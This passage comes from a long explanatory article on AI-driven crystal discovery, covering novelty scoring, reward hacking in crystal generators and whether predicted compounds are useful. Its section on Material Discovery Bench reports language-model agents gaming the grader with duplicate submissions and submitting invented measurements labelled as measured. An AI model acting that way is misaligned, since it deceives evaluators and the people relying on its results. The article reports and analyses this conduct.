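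The curators are right that a repeat does no harm in an archive of experiments, but their argument does not apply to GNoME, because its headline result was a count and each repeat makes that count too high. The curators themselves contrast their archive with computed lists of new crystals.

### Scoring novelty by degree

If a yes-or-no check is too crude, a program could report how far a crystal is from its nearest known relative. *Continuous SUN* proposes such a score, with

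distance = 0.78 × (difference in composition) + 0.22 × (difference in structure)

The composition term is small when the elements are chemically similar, and the structure term uses average distances between neighbouring atoms. A crystal's novelty is its distance to the nearest training crystal. The table compares the usual form of zinc oxide with three other crystals, and StructureMatcher labels all three "different".

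| Compared with zinc oxide | Distance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Zinc oxide in the rock-salt structure | 0.11 |
| Gallium nitride in the same structure | 0.70 |
| Bismuth telluride | 0.88 |

This would help with the cases above. TbSmSeO₂ would probably get a low novelty score if the list contained another rare-earth compound of the same type. TaCr₂O₆ would also be close to TaCrO₄, since their compositions differ by only one atom in 18, which is chromium in TaCr₂O₆ and tantalum in TaCrO₄.

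The full score multiplies novelty by uniqueness and stability. The stability term falls steadily from 1 on the hull to 0 at 429 meV per atom above it, so crystals well above the usual limit of 100 meV per atom still get some credit. This is probably why MatterGen and Chemeleon2 scored higher than real held-out crystals. High novelty also doesn't guarantee quality. CDVAE had the highest average novelty of the seven generators, but most of its five most novel crystals were predicted to be highly unstable.

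The score is also a poor training reward when used carelessly. After training on it with equal weights, Chemeleon2 generated 10,000 crystals with only 287 different formulas, and 900 of the crystals were CsHg₅. Its original reward had produced 6,807 formulas. The program had checked uniqueness only within batches of 160. Raising the weight on uniqueness tenfold increased the number of formulas to 1,980.

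Novelty checks that use continuous distances also depend on the reference list. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a fingerprint from the same family as Kurlin's to search 170,513 ICSD structures, which exclude disordered structures, so the search cannot find a disordered parent, however good the distance is.

### When a new composition is valuable

A new composition in a known family can still be worth finding. Juelsholt suggests two tests for a new composition in a solid solution. The first is whether it extends what chemists knew, for example by showing that certain elements form a solid solution at all, or by reaching an unexplored part of the composition range. The second is whether the exact composition matters for some property.

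Even a small change can pass the second test. Lanthanum copper oxide is an insulator, but it becomes a superconductor when strontium replaces a few per cent of the lanthanum, and it works best at a particular strontium content. By a strict structural standard, that discovery was only another composition in a solid solution. In Juelsholt's view, TaCr₂O₆ fails both tests, because chemists had already mapped the series and the known compound TaCrO₄ is reported to be stiffer.

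A program can do part of the first test. Huang and colleagues used their disorder-aware labels to group related entries in the ICSD. One group contains 145 entries in which iron and magnesium share a site, with varying amounts of iron. A search that used such groups could report "new composition in a known family" separately from "new structure". The second test requires a measured or calculated property.

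## What generators do when rewarded for the metric

A flaw in a stability or novelty check does limited damage when researchers apply the check once to a list of crystals they already have. But if they train a generator to pass the check, each round of training increases the share of crystals that pass because of the flaw. This is reward hacking, in which a program scores well on a reward without achieving what its designers wanted.

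Pawan Prakash of the University of Florida and colleagues were trying to build a better crystal generator. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, published in October 2026, documents five cases from the project in which training led the generator to score well with crystals that nobody would want. They changed the reward each time.

### How the experiment worked

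The team started with OMatG, which had combined stability and novelty well in Karmush and colleagues' DFT tests. The pretrained version was trained on MP20, the standard set of small Materials Project crystals. To make a crystal, OMatG starts with atoms at random positions in a random cell, with no elements assigned. A neural network then moves the atoms and reshapes the cell over 63 steps. Each atom receives its element at one of these steps, sampled from probabilities the network predicts, and keeps it to the end.

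Other researchers who applied reinforcement learning to generators of this kind had mostly kept the elements fixed or changed them indirectly. Prakash and colleagues could train the choice of elements directly because the probability of each draw is known exactly.

In each round of training, the program generated four groups of 16 crystals. All the crystals in a group started from the same random noise and diverged through chance in the later steps. The program relaxed each crystal with a potential called UMA, calculated a reward and converted it to an advantage, which measures how far the reward is above or below the group's average, as in Chemeleon2. For every element drawn, training then tried to increase

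(new probability ÷ old probability) × advantage

The old probability is the one the network gave a choice when it made the crystal, and the new one is what the adjusted network would give the same choice. If a crystal with lithium on some site scores above its group's average, the network becomes more likely to put lithium there. The algorithm gives no extra credit for changing a probability by more than 20 per cent, which keeps the steps small, and a separate penalty discourages departures from the pretrained generator. A full run produced 48,000 crystals over 750 rounds and took about eight hours on one Nvidia B200 chip.

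To compare versions, the team submitted 2,500 crystals from each to LeMat-GenBench. They relaxed the crystals first, so the results are not comparable with the earlier leaderboard scores, which were for unrelaxed crystals. A crystal counted as metastable only if it was metastable under at least two of the benchmark's three potentials.

### Five rewards and how each went wrong

The first reward measured how far the atoms moved during relaxation, with less movement scoring higher. Little movement means the forces on the atoms are already nearly balanced, but that can happen at high energy as well as low, so the reward gave no information about energy. The generator produced crystals whose atoms barely moved but whose energies were implausible. When the team made the relaxation stricter, the rewards within a group differed by only about 0.045 ångströms, which was noise, and learning stopped.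 The team then switched to rewards based on energy.

The next reward was formation energy. After 350 rounds, the median crystal had a very low formation energy, −2.31 eV per atom, but it was 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, the worst result of any run in that comparison. The generator had converged on strongly bonded fluorides such as Cs₂LiYbF₆. The share of its crystals containing fluorine rose from 14 to 91 per cent, and the share containing ytterbium from 1 to 73 per cent. Fluorine bonds strongly to most metals, so these crystals had very low energies compared with the pure elements, but other fluorides had even lower energies. The Materials Project had to withdraw faulty energies for ytterbium, but Prakash and colleagues did not test whether a similar error caused the increase in ytterbium.

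The team next used energy above hull because it accounts for competing phases. At first, they gave the highest reward in each group to the crystal with the lowest value, with no limit on how far below the hull it could score. The generator moved into a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the UMA potential placed far below the hull, partly because of errors in the potential and partly because of a shortage of competing phases. The team then set the reward to zero for any crystal on or below the hull, as Chemeleon2's reward already did, so that crystals further below the hull received no extra reward.

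Cao and Wang did not report a similar drift with CrystalFormer's unlimited reward, but they would have had trouble noticing one, because they scored the results with the same potential.

With depth worth nothing, the generator moved to places where it was easy to get near the hull. It began to produce compounds of oxygen and fluorine, such as F₁₇O₃, with few known phases to compete against. Both elements are gases at room temperature. These crystals also scored well on a small geometry term that was still in the reward. Over 750 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11 to 59 per cent. The team tried adding a penalty for choosing elements differently from the pretrained generator, but the share still rose from 12 to 60 per cent on a separate set of test inputs. (The penalty in the final version was ten times stronger.)

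Withholding credit on sparse hulls worked. The program counted the reference phases made from a crystal's elements that lay within 1 meV per atom of the hull. If there were fewer than 12, it set the crystal's advantage to zero and left the crystal out of the group average. The fluorine share then fell from 12 to 7 per cent, and oxides rich in copper and silver replaced the oxygen–fluorine compounds. The median crystal had about 32 reference phases, compared with 3 in the run without the rule.

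This rule created the fifth problem. Training makes below-average crystals less likely, but the rule gives crystals in sparse hulls an advantage of zero, so training never penalised them. In one run, their share rose from 19 to 58 per cent, and almost all the growth came from crystals of a single element.

These were familiar elements in unusual packings. Magnesium normally has a hexagonal structure, for example, but the generator arranged its atoms in the face-centred cubic pattern of copper. This packing has an energy close to that of ordinary magnesium and matches no reference crystal, so the benchmark accepted it as a metastable, unique and novel material. The team also ran 20 of the packings through MatterGen's published evaluation program, which accepted 16.

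Reinforcement learning was clearly responsible for the single-element crystals. A second version of OMatG, pretrained on the much larger Alexandria database, had none among its mSUN hits in a sample of 1,000. After reinforcement learning with an earlier form of the reward, it had 104. The team fixed the problem by giving every single-element crystal the lowest stability score.

### The final reward

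After these changes, Prakash and colleagues had the reward

r = −1 + c(s + n + 1) + 0.4d

The stability term s is minus the energy above hull in eV per atom, limited to between −1 and 0. It is also −1 for single-element crystals and for crystals more than 100 meV per atom below the hull, since the team treats energies that low as a failure of the potential. The term n runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for crystals that are both unique and novel. The term d, also from 0 to 1, favours crystals that bring the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of MP20. The term c discourages repeated compositions. It is 1 when up to three crystals in a group share a composition and falls to 0 when six do.

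When c is 1, the reward is s + n + 0.4d. A crystal 80 meV above the hull scores only 0.08 less than one on the hull, while novelty and uniqueness together are worth 1. The reward therefore favors producing new crystals much more than moving from metastable to stable ones.

### Scores and actual compounds

The table shows the benchmark's counts for 2,500 crystals from each source. The second-to-last column is calculated from Prakash and colleagues' published shares of hits on sparse hulls. A hull counts as well populated under the rule above if it has at least 12 reference phases.

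| Source of crystals | mSUN hits | Hits that are compounds | Compounds on well-populated hulls | SUN hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained OMatG | 336 | 329 | about 263 | 8 |
| OMatG, reward without the single-element rule | 939 | 437 | about 344 | not given |
| OMatG, final reward | 1,138 | 1,134 | about 871 | 7 |
| Chemeleon2, its own reward | 915 | 906 | about 843 | 36 |
| Chemeleon2, final reward from this study | 1,093 | 1,093 | about 1,070 | 52 |

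Without the last rule, the mSUN score rose 2.8-fold while the number of compounds rose by only a third. The score alone would have made the training look like a great success, although more than half of the hits were repacked elements. With the rule, the score rose 3.4-fold and the number of compounds rose with it.

The number of strictly stable new crystals did not rise at all, going from 8 to 7. This is what one would expect from a reward that hardly distinguishes 80 meV from zero. *MatMind* describes a stability reward with a different shape. It is 1 below a lower limit a, 0 above an upper limit b, and in between

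[(b − E) ÷ (b − a)]^γ

where E is the energy above hull and γ is greater than 1. With invented limits of 0 and 100 meV and γ = 2, a crystal at 80 meV would get 0.04, one at 20 meV would get 0.64 and one on the hull would get 1. Most of the reward is then for the last step towards stability. Like the final OMatG reward, it gives no credit for extra depth.

The share of crystals that passed the benchmark's basic structural validity checks also fell, from 94 per cent for the pretrained generator to 70 per cent for the trained one. The mSUN score already accounts for this drop.

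The last row of the table comes from swapping the two generators' rewards. OMatG with the final reward has the highest total mSUN. On well-populated hulls alone, Chemeleon2 with the same reward does better, and Chemeleon2 with its original reward nearly matches OMatG. These results come from single training runs, and small choices had large effects. For instance, when the team relaxed Chemeleon2's crystals before calculating the new reward, its mSUN hits fell from 1,093 to 587.

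When the exchange was reversed and OMatG was trained on Chemeleon2's reward, 4.1 per cent of its 465 mSUN hits were single elements, compared with 1.0 per cent for Chemeleon2. Neither the reward nor the benchmark penalises single elements, but Chemeleon2's network rarely produces them. A reward that fails to exclude certain crystals may therefore cause no trouble until someone uses it to train a generator that produces them more often.

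### Did the training itself help?

A generator could seem to improve only because the team had tested more crystals. To check this, Prakash and colleagues drew 47,795 crystals from the pretrained OMatG, about as many as a training run uses, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Only 192 were mSUN hits, because most of the others were already known. In a second control, they trained the model on atomic positions and the cell but not on the choice of elements. That gave 245 hits, fewer than before training.

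The controls support the team's view that most of the gain comes from learning which elements to combine, but neither is a perfect comparison. The first ranked crystals by stability and ignored novelty, and the second rewarded stability alone. At the pretrained generator's rate of 13.4 per cent, the 47,795 crystals should have contained about 6,400 mSUN hits, less any duplicates, so a filter for all three criteria could have filled the list of 2,500 with hits. Training increases the share of hits in later samples, so a researcher who needs many of them has fewer crystals to generate and check. For strictly stable new crystals, the simple selection did far better, with 72 SUN hits against 7.

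The team acknowledges that the reward and the benchmark also overlap. Both score novelty and uniqueness, both use UMA (one of three potentials in the benchmark), and both build their hulls from the same reference data. Removing the novelty and uniqueness term from the reward lowered the mSUN score from 45.5 to 39.3 per cent, still well above the original 13.4, so about 80 per cent of the gain did not depend on that term. The benchmark's novelty test was also harder, because it compares crystals with more than five million others, while the reward compared them only with MP20.

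### The DFT check

DFT was not used in the reward, so it is a more independent test. The team calculated DFT energies for 88 crystals from several stages of the project. On well-populated hulls, DFT and UMA gave the same classification, metastable or not, in 63 of 67 cases, and the average difference was 16 meV per atom. For the final generator, the classifications matched in 20 of 22 cases.

This is good evidence that the final generator was not mainly exploiting errors in UMA. It is weaker evidence that the crystals are metastable, because the DFT hull uses the same collection of phases and has the same gaps. DFT and UMA also agreed in 19 of 21 cases on sparse hulls, but the team does not regard those crystals as confirmed. Nine of the final generator's 22 crystals had at least 12 reference phases on UMA's hull but fewer than 12 on the DFT hull. One of the nine, LuPr₂Sm₅, had only four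 on the DFT hull.

The test was also lenient, because it checked only whether both methods put a crystal on the same side of the 100 meV limit. For Co₁₀Ho, UMA gave 101 meV per atom and DFT gave 283, which counted as agreement because both are above the limit. For crystals with well-populated hulls, DFT values averaged 10 meV per atom higher than UMA values, as expected from the winner's curse.

### What the final generator still produces

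Among the final generator's mSUN hits, 23.5 per cent were on sparse hulls, close to the 21.7 per cent before training, but the number of such hits rose from about 73 to 267. Prakash and colleagues recommend treating them as candidates until someone has calculated the missing competing phases. They also tried giving every crystal on a sparse hull the lowest stability score, which cut the share to 3.6 per cent but reduced the total to 841 hits. This version had about 811 hits on well-populated hulls, only 60 fewer than the final generator.

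The rules also do not address a possible problem with formulas that combine several rare earths. Of the final generator's 22 DFT-checked crystals on well-populated hulls, 12 contain at least two rare earths, counting yttrium as one. They include Nd₈TmY, ErNd₇SmTm and HoNdPrTb₅, which contain only rare-earth metals. Melting those metals together would probably produce a solid solution, for the reasons that apply to TbSmSeO₂. The team chose the sample partly by the number of elements, so it doesn't show how common such formulas are in the full output.

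The average formation energy of valid crystals fits the same pattern. It rose from −0.733 eV per atom before training to −0.055 after it, so the typical crystal is now hardly more stable than its separate elements. This is normal for mixtures of similar metals, such as neodymium and thulium, which gain or lose little energy when they mix. Many different arrangements of them will therefore lie within 100 meV per atom of the hull, and each new ratio gives a new formula. The rule against single elements may therefore have left the generator free to earn reward in a similar way, by combining several nearly interchangeable elements. The team looked for a shift to other crystals after adding the rule and found none, but it was looking for families of compounds on sparse hulls, and many of these mixtures are on hulls that count as well populated.

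Chemeleon2 shows similar behaviour. Park and Walsh list examples from the areas where it generates most after training, including TbHo₃ErTmSiTe₃As₂, CsRbKI₃ and NdGdAsI. They describe the generator settling on low-energy structures and then varying them by mixing in more elements. They also note that such complex compositions could be disordered in reality, a possibility they left outside their study. Neither reward estimates disorder, so neither penalises a generator for assigning similar metals to separate sites.

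### Collapse onto a few compositions

Other groups that have trained crystal generators with reinforcement learning mostly report a different failure, in which the generator keeps producing the same few compositions. Chemeleon2 did this when Park and Walsh removed its rewards for variety. Their novelty measure compared structures, so a small change to the cell or the atoms' positions could count as a new crystal. The generator could therefore satisfy the remaining rewards with one favourable composition.

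Chen and colleagues saw variety fall when they trained MatInvent to produce crystals with a density of 18 grams per cubic centimetre, partly because they reused earlier high-scoring crystals to speed up learning. Lowering the reward each time a structure or composition came up again restored variety with almost no loss of speed. *PLaID++* (2025), which presents a generator based on a language model, reports that variety collapsed when the developers did not raise the randomness of its output as training went on. The model also memorised examples instead of learning from the reward when the text format for crystals was poorly chosen.

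When Prakash and colleagues removed the term d, the generator used a much narrower range of elements. They do not count this collapse as gaming the reward, unlike their five exploits. A collapsed generator can still produce a useful crystal, whereas a repacked metal or a fictitious lithium oxide is of no use.

A common defence against both problems is to penalise the generator for departing from its original version. Chen and colleagues found that without this penalty, training could fail completely because the generator drifted so far that it no longer made chemically reasonable crystals. A large penalty preserved variety but slowed learning. In the OMatG project, a weak penalty did not stop the drift towards fluorine, and the team had to correct the reward itself.

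### Language-model agents and Material Discovery Bench

Training adjusted the programs in these studies to fit a reward. Language models can also exploit a scoring system while they work on a task, without further training. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* gives examples from a search for new computer chip materials. Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up that announced $9 million in funding in August 2026, has a commercial interest in the subject, though the results do not make the technology it sells look good.

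The task was to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool chips stacked on top of one another. Seven language models worked as agents, with runs of 30 to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that such models read and write). A successful candidate had to meet several computed requirements at once:

- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin
- a dielectric constant below 10, to limit electrical interference
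- minimum values for two measures of stiffness
- stability under small vibrations

The agents produced more than 500 candidates that the company describes as previously unknown. According to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*, the benchmark counted a material as new if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions. Some of the compositions may therefore already be known.

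Each agent also had to write a recipe for making its material. Researchers with experience in thin-film deposition, from PhDs to professors, wrote the marking criteria. A language model marked each recipe against the criteria, and the company reports that the experts reviewed and calibrated its marking. The table gives the results for the four models with published verdicts.

| Model | Successful candidates per run | Novel submissions | Recipes critically flawed (%) | Worth trying but unlikely to work (%) | Plausible (%) |
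|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of more than 500 recipes was plausible. The most common fault was the lack of a reasonable way for the desired phase to form. These ratings apply to the recipes rather than the materials, so an expert might find a way to make some of the other materials. The plausible recipe has only been screened by a language model, which doesn't prove that it works.

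Several agents also found ways around the scoring rules. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by repeating its unit cell to make larger and larger blocks. The novelty checker counted these as different crystals because it compared only the cells as submitted. Claude Opus 5 did the same 10 times in another run. StructureMatcher, which reduces crystals to their smallest repeating cells, should catch these duplicates.

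In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities. Its instructions were to submit only measured values, which here presumably means values from its own simulations, and included a warning that the grader would recalculate them. One of its tables, for a series of very thin, diamond-like sheets of carbon and hydrogen, lists conductivities of 684 for C₂H and 658 for C₄H, both marked as measured, and 660 for C₃H, marked as never measured.

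The same series shows how an agent can raise its score without breaking a rule. Fable 5 wrote that "each distinct composition adds a ~0.74-scoring candidate" and then planned C₈H. Each extra layer of carbon gives a new formula with nearly the same properties, much as swapping one rare earth for another does in GNoME's list.

Discovered Materials found less of this behaviour in OpenAI's models, which were more likely to become confused during long runs. The comparison is rough because the company published a few striking cases and no overall rates by model. Its researchers are trying to make the candidate with the plausible recipe. According to EconoTimes, they had not reported success by 20 October 2026. The company also says it has made heat-conducting materials that perform as well as existing products, but has not said that they were candidates from the benchmark.

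## Whether the compounds are useful

Unlike the agents in that benchmark, which searched for a useful property, GNoME searched only for stability. When Berkeley Lab announced the results in 2023, it said that about 380,000 of the structures were predicted to be stable, "making them potentially useful in future technologies". A compound that falls apart is rarely useful, but a stable one may be a metal or an insulator, magnetic or not, and its energy above hull gives almost no indication of which.

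A compound that has some function, and so counts as a material in Cheetham and Seshadri's sense, may still never be used. It has to do a job better or more cheaply than existing materials, and withstand the conditions it works in.

### What a use requires

Sometimes the useful form of a compound is not the most stable one. Hafnium oxide has a ferroelectric form that can store data because a voltage can reverse its electric polarisation. This form typically lies about 50 meV per atom above the ordinary one. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) describes a search for related oxides. The researchers therefore asked MatterGen for crystals about 100 meV per atom above the hull. A search limited to crystals on the hull would have excluded the form they wanted.

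Cost can also rule out a compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues made three new compounds by arc melting, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, which are between 63 and 93 per cent platinum by weight. They reported the compounds' structures but no functional property that might justify the price.

Some elements are unsuitable for nearly any product. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries in GNoME's public list that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,529 that contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. All six elements are radioactive, and these entries make up nearly 11 per cent of the list. About 6,754 entries contain actinium, although a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. Medical researchers have studied actinium for treating cancer, but Cheetham and Seshadri say its ionic compounds have no industrial applications. Users can easily filter out unwanted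 elements, as the A-Lab team did before choosing its targets.

The other requirements are harder to screen for, and each one rules out more compounds. Suppose an application has four of these requirements, and one in ten stable compounds meets each of them, independently of the others. Then one in 10,000 would meet all four, or about 38 of GNoME's 381,000. Knowing that all 381,000 are stable would not help anyone find those 38. The number may be lower still, because requirements often conflict.

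### Lithium conductors: two requirements in conflict

The GNoME paper gives few examples of what its compounds could be used for, and all of them are lithium conductors, which could serve as solid electrolytes in batteries. A solid electrolyte sits between the two electrodes and must let lithium ions through without reacting with either one.

Cheetham and Seshadri found the proposed conductors encouraging but objected that they contain soft anions such as telluride and iodide. These large negative ions hold their outer electrons loosely, so the positive electrode can oxidise them, but they also bind lithium weakly, which lets lithium ions move easily. Hard anions such as oxide and fluoride resist oxidation but bind lithium strongly, so their compounds usually conduct poorly.

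The ordinary hull does not reveal this problem, because it compares a crystal only with mixtures that contain the same atoms. In a battery, the electrolyte can also gain or lose lithium at the electrodes. To account for this, researchers replace the energy E with

Φ = E − n(μ₀ − eV)

where n is the number of lithium atoms in the crystal, μ₀ is the energy per atom of lithium metal, e is the charge of an electron and V is the electrode's voltage relative to lithium metal. A higher voltage favours phases with less lithium. The range of voltages over which a crystal stays on the hull built from Φ is its electrochemical stability window.

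Lithium iodide and lithium fluoride show how much the window can vary. Both are stable, with an energy above hull of zero. Forming them from the elements releases about 2.8 and 6.4 eV per lithium atom, so the iodide starts to lose its lithium at about 2.8 volts and the fluoride at about 6.4. Many lithium-ion batteries have positive electrodes near 4 volts, where the iodide would decompose but the fluoride would remain stable. Ranking the two by decomposition enthalpy would put the fluoride well ahead, even though lithium ions move far more easily through the iodide.

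Whether a window is wide enough depends on the device. Lithium iodide works well in pacemaker batteries, which supply about 2.8 volts and have iodine as the positive electrode.

Requirements can also conflict in flow batteries, which store energy in pumped liquids. Physics Magazine describes an organic compound, found with the help of AI, that lasted 1,000 times longer than earlier candidates but was not soluble enough.

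### Asking a generator for a property

One remedy is to include the desired property in the search. MatInvent does this with a reward, and MatterGen with extra training on labelled crystals. In one test, Zeni and colleagues searched for crystals with a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed from all sides) above 400 GPa, using at most 180 DFT calculations of the property. MatterGen produced 106 that were also unique, novel and within 100 meV per atom of the hull. Screening a list of existing candidates produced 40, and the labelled training data contained only two.

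MatterGen can also be used to target two properties at once. Zeni and colleagues used it to look for strongly magnetic crystals made from elements with a low supply risk, measured by how concentrated each element's production is. Cobalt and gadolinium almost disappeared from the results. This addresses part of the cost problem, but they note that a practical permanent magnet also needs high coercivity (resistance to losing its magnetisation), a suitable magnetic order and a high enough working temperature.

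These successes are measured against computed properties. For a laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target values of the bulk modulus, narrowed them to 75 and tried to make four. One attempt succeeded, producing TaCr₂O₆, or more precisely the disordered tantalum–chromium oxide discussed above. Juelsholt disputes that this compound is new.

| | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
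|---|---|
| Target given to MatterGen | 200 |
| DFT value for the ordered crystal | 222 |
| Four measurements | 158 ± 11 |
| Highest of the four measurements | 169 |
| Known compound Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ | 181 |

Zeni and colleagues took 169 GPa, the highest of four measurements, as their best estimate, because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it less stiff. That is within 20 per cent of the target, as the paper claims, while 158 GPa is 21 per cent below it. Their argument is reasonable, but choosing the highest measurement also makes an overestimate more likely.

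The measurement itself depends partly on a calculation. The team pressed a tiny tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus Y, the stiffness in one direction, and converted it with

bulk modulus = Y ÷ [3(1 − 2ν)]

Here ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. The team used a value of 0.30, calculated with DFT. With the same Y, a ratio of 0.25 would give 135 GPa instead of 169, and 0.33 would give 199.

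Disorder probably does not explain why the sample was softer than predicted. Two other ordered arrangements of the same atoms gave about 219 GPa in DFT, close to the original 222. Gaps in the sample, impurities, a different composition or an error in the conversion are more likely causes.

Juelsholt argues that MatterGen missed the better material, since the known compound reaches 181 GPa. But the 12 GPa difference is about as large as the scatter in the team's measurements, and the two figures come from different samples. MatterGen's target was also 200 GPa, not the highest possible value. The team discarded candidates that matched known crystals, so a working novelty check would have removed the known compound if MatterGen had generated it.

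The comparison undermines the idea that the new composition is useful, because there is no sign that it outperforms its known relative. Juelsholt calls both materials superhard, but their bulk moduli are close to steel's, which is about 160 GPa. Bulk modulus is also a poor measure of hardness, which is resistance to permanent denting. Osmium, for example, is nearly as hard to compress as diamond but much easier to scratch. Zeni and colleagues themselves say that a superhard material needs a high shear modulus as well.

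A computed property, like computed stability, is a proxy objective. Bulk modulus stands in for hardness, DFT values for measurements, and often a trained network's predictions for DFT values. Selecting the best candidates at each step favours those whose property the model overestimates, just as selecting for low energy favours compounds whose energy is underestimated.

Searching for a property can also lead to compounds whose stability is less certain. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose three of their 34 targets partly because calculations predicted superconducting transitions above 2 K. LaRuC₂ and NbNi₂B₂ did not form, and ScCrC₂ formed but turned out to be known already. All three lay on the hull calculated with one functional and 23 to 28 meV per atom above the hull calculated with another, though three compounds are too few to establish a pattern.

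### The case for long lists

A compound with no practical use can still help researchers. An actinium compound that nobody will ever make may be a useful training example for a machine-learned potential. GNoME's data seem to have helped in this way. On the Matbench Discovery test, a potential trained on them was far more precise than MACE-MP-0, an earlier potential trained on Materials Project data. The networks also differed in design, so the data may not account for the whole improvement. The new entries also fill gaps in the hull and, if their energies are correct, make later stability estimates more reliable.

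Long lists also give researchers more compounds to screen later. Researchers have already searched the large databases for superconductors and various kinds of magnet. If property predictions become accurate and need little compute, researchers can run them on all 381,000 compounds without repeating GNoME's work.

There is some historical support too, since Cheetham and Seshadri found that most breakthroughs came from compounds already on record. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, for example, but nobody discovered until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 K, a remarkably high temperature for such a simple compound. A search limited to compounds with an obvious use would have rejected it.

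However, magnesium diboride already existed, so physicists could test a sample without first working out how to make it. They can't do that with an entry in GNoME's list. Leslie Schoop told 404 Media that chemists already have about 50,000 distinct inorganic crystals and know the properties of only a fraction of them, so predicting properties might be more useful than predicting new compounds. Cheetham said that someone looking for a material for a particular job would not start by searching two million compositions. Both objections are about what to do first, and they weaken as property predictions improve.

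### What has come of the lists

By late 2026, chemists had made some of the predicted compounds, but most reports describe their structure rather than their function. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified 17 GNoME structures that experimenters had recently made. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) used a synthesizability classifier to screen 4.4 million structures from GNoME, Alexandria and the Materials Project. They tried to make 24 of them. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 had the target structure. One of the seven was an almost pure sample of GNoME's Nd₃BTeO₉, which an earlier paper had already reported making. The team identified the products by X-ray diffraction and did not report testing them for any use.

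*Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME* (Naganuma and Kitagawa, 2026) describes how a magnet from GNoME's list was made and tested. The researchers were looking for magnets without rare earths and chose this compound for its unusual layered structure. They melted the elements together, heated the product at 800 °C for four days and found a single phase whose X-ray pattern fitted the structure GNoME predicted. The compound stays magnetic up to 1,039 K. Its coercivity is only 3.7 oersteds, which makes it a soft magnet, the type used in transformers, rather than a permanent magnet. The measured magnetic moment was within about 10 per cent of their calculated value.

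The magnet MnFeCo₄Si₂ works, but iron stays magnetic to almost the same temperature and is more strongly magnetic per gram. Half the atoms in the compound are cobalt, which is expensive.

The compound may not be new either. GNoME's structure has the same sequence of layers as a Heusler alloy viewed along the diagonal of its cube, except that iron and manganese alternate on sites they could otherwise share. If the structure is really cubic, the cell drawn along that diagonal should be 2√6, or 4.899, times as tall as it is wide. The measured ratio is 4.898, which agrees within measurement uncertainty. Heusler alloys of cobalt and silicon with manganese and iron mixed on one site were already well-known magnets.

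The X-ray fit cannot easily distinguish the two possibilities because iron and manganese scatter X-rays almost identically. Naganuma and Kitagawa also did not report a fit to a disordered structure. A cubic crystal would also help explain the low coercivity, which they found surprising for a layered compound. GNoME may therefore have led them to a good magnet from an already known family.

Older methods still find compounds with interesting properties. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* reports that chemists grew crystals from molten metal and discovered GdNiSn₄, which has a new structure type. They measured its magnetism, electrical resistance and heat capacity, and found complex magnetic behaviour. DFT places the compound on the hull, but the Materials Project had not predicted it, and MatterGen and DiffCSP++ failed to reproduce its structure in the researchers' tests. GdNiSn₄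 has no practical use yet, so exploratory synthesis does not guarantee one either.

### Putting measurements in the loop

*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends autonomous laboratories that feed measured properties back into the search, so that experiments correct the proxies. A-Lab adjusted its recipes until the target formed, but it did not choose new targets based on how the products performed.

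Even after a successful synthesis, a sample often needs further processing before its properties can be measured. A furnace may produce a loose powder, but testing a thermoelectric material, which converts heat into electricity, usually requires a dense, shaped piece. The 2026 review therefore recommends designing laboratories to produce samples close to the form needed for measurement.

Some laboratories already run closed-loop searches for useful properties. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes work by Attia and colleagues, who wanted batteries to charge quickly without wearing out. Their program predicted each battery's lifetime from its first few cycles and used the predictions to search 224 charging schedules in 16 days. The team then tested the results, because an early prediction of lifetime, like computed stability, is a proxy. In another project, Dave and colleagues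 followed a robotic search for high conductivity with tests in complete battery cells, since good conductivity alone does not make a good battery. Attia's search optimized how existing batteries are charged, which is easier than finding, making and testing a new crystal.

*The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that scarce data and difficult synthesis make materials a different problem from images or language, and that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight. Laboratories can supply more data, but slowly. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. At that rate, trying one recipe for each of GNoME's 381,000 stable compounds would take about 50 years, not including the time needed to measure useful properties.

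## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

If testing GNoME's list would take a laboratory 50 years, researchers will keep relying on computed scores. How they should correct those scores depends on why the scores fail. Searching harder makes the problem worse if optimisation breaks the link between a score and real value, but if the score was incomplete from the start, searching less hard won't fix it.

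Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the collapse of a statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The term therefore applies only if the relationship existed beforehand and optimisation broke it. In their basic model, someone keeps every option whose measured value passes a threshold, which is how GNoME's energy filter works. They also mention evolutionary selection, where the options chosen in one round produce the candidates for the next, as GNoME's stable crystals did.

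### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

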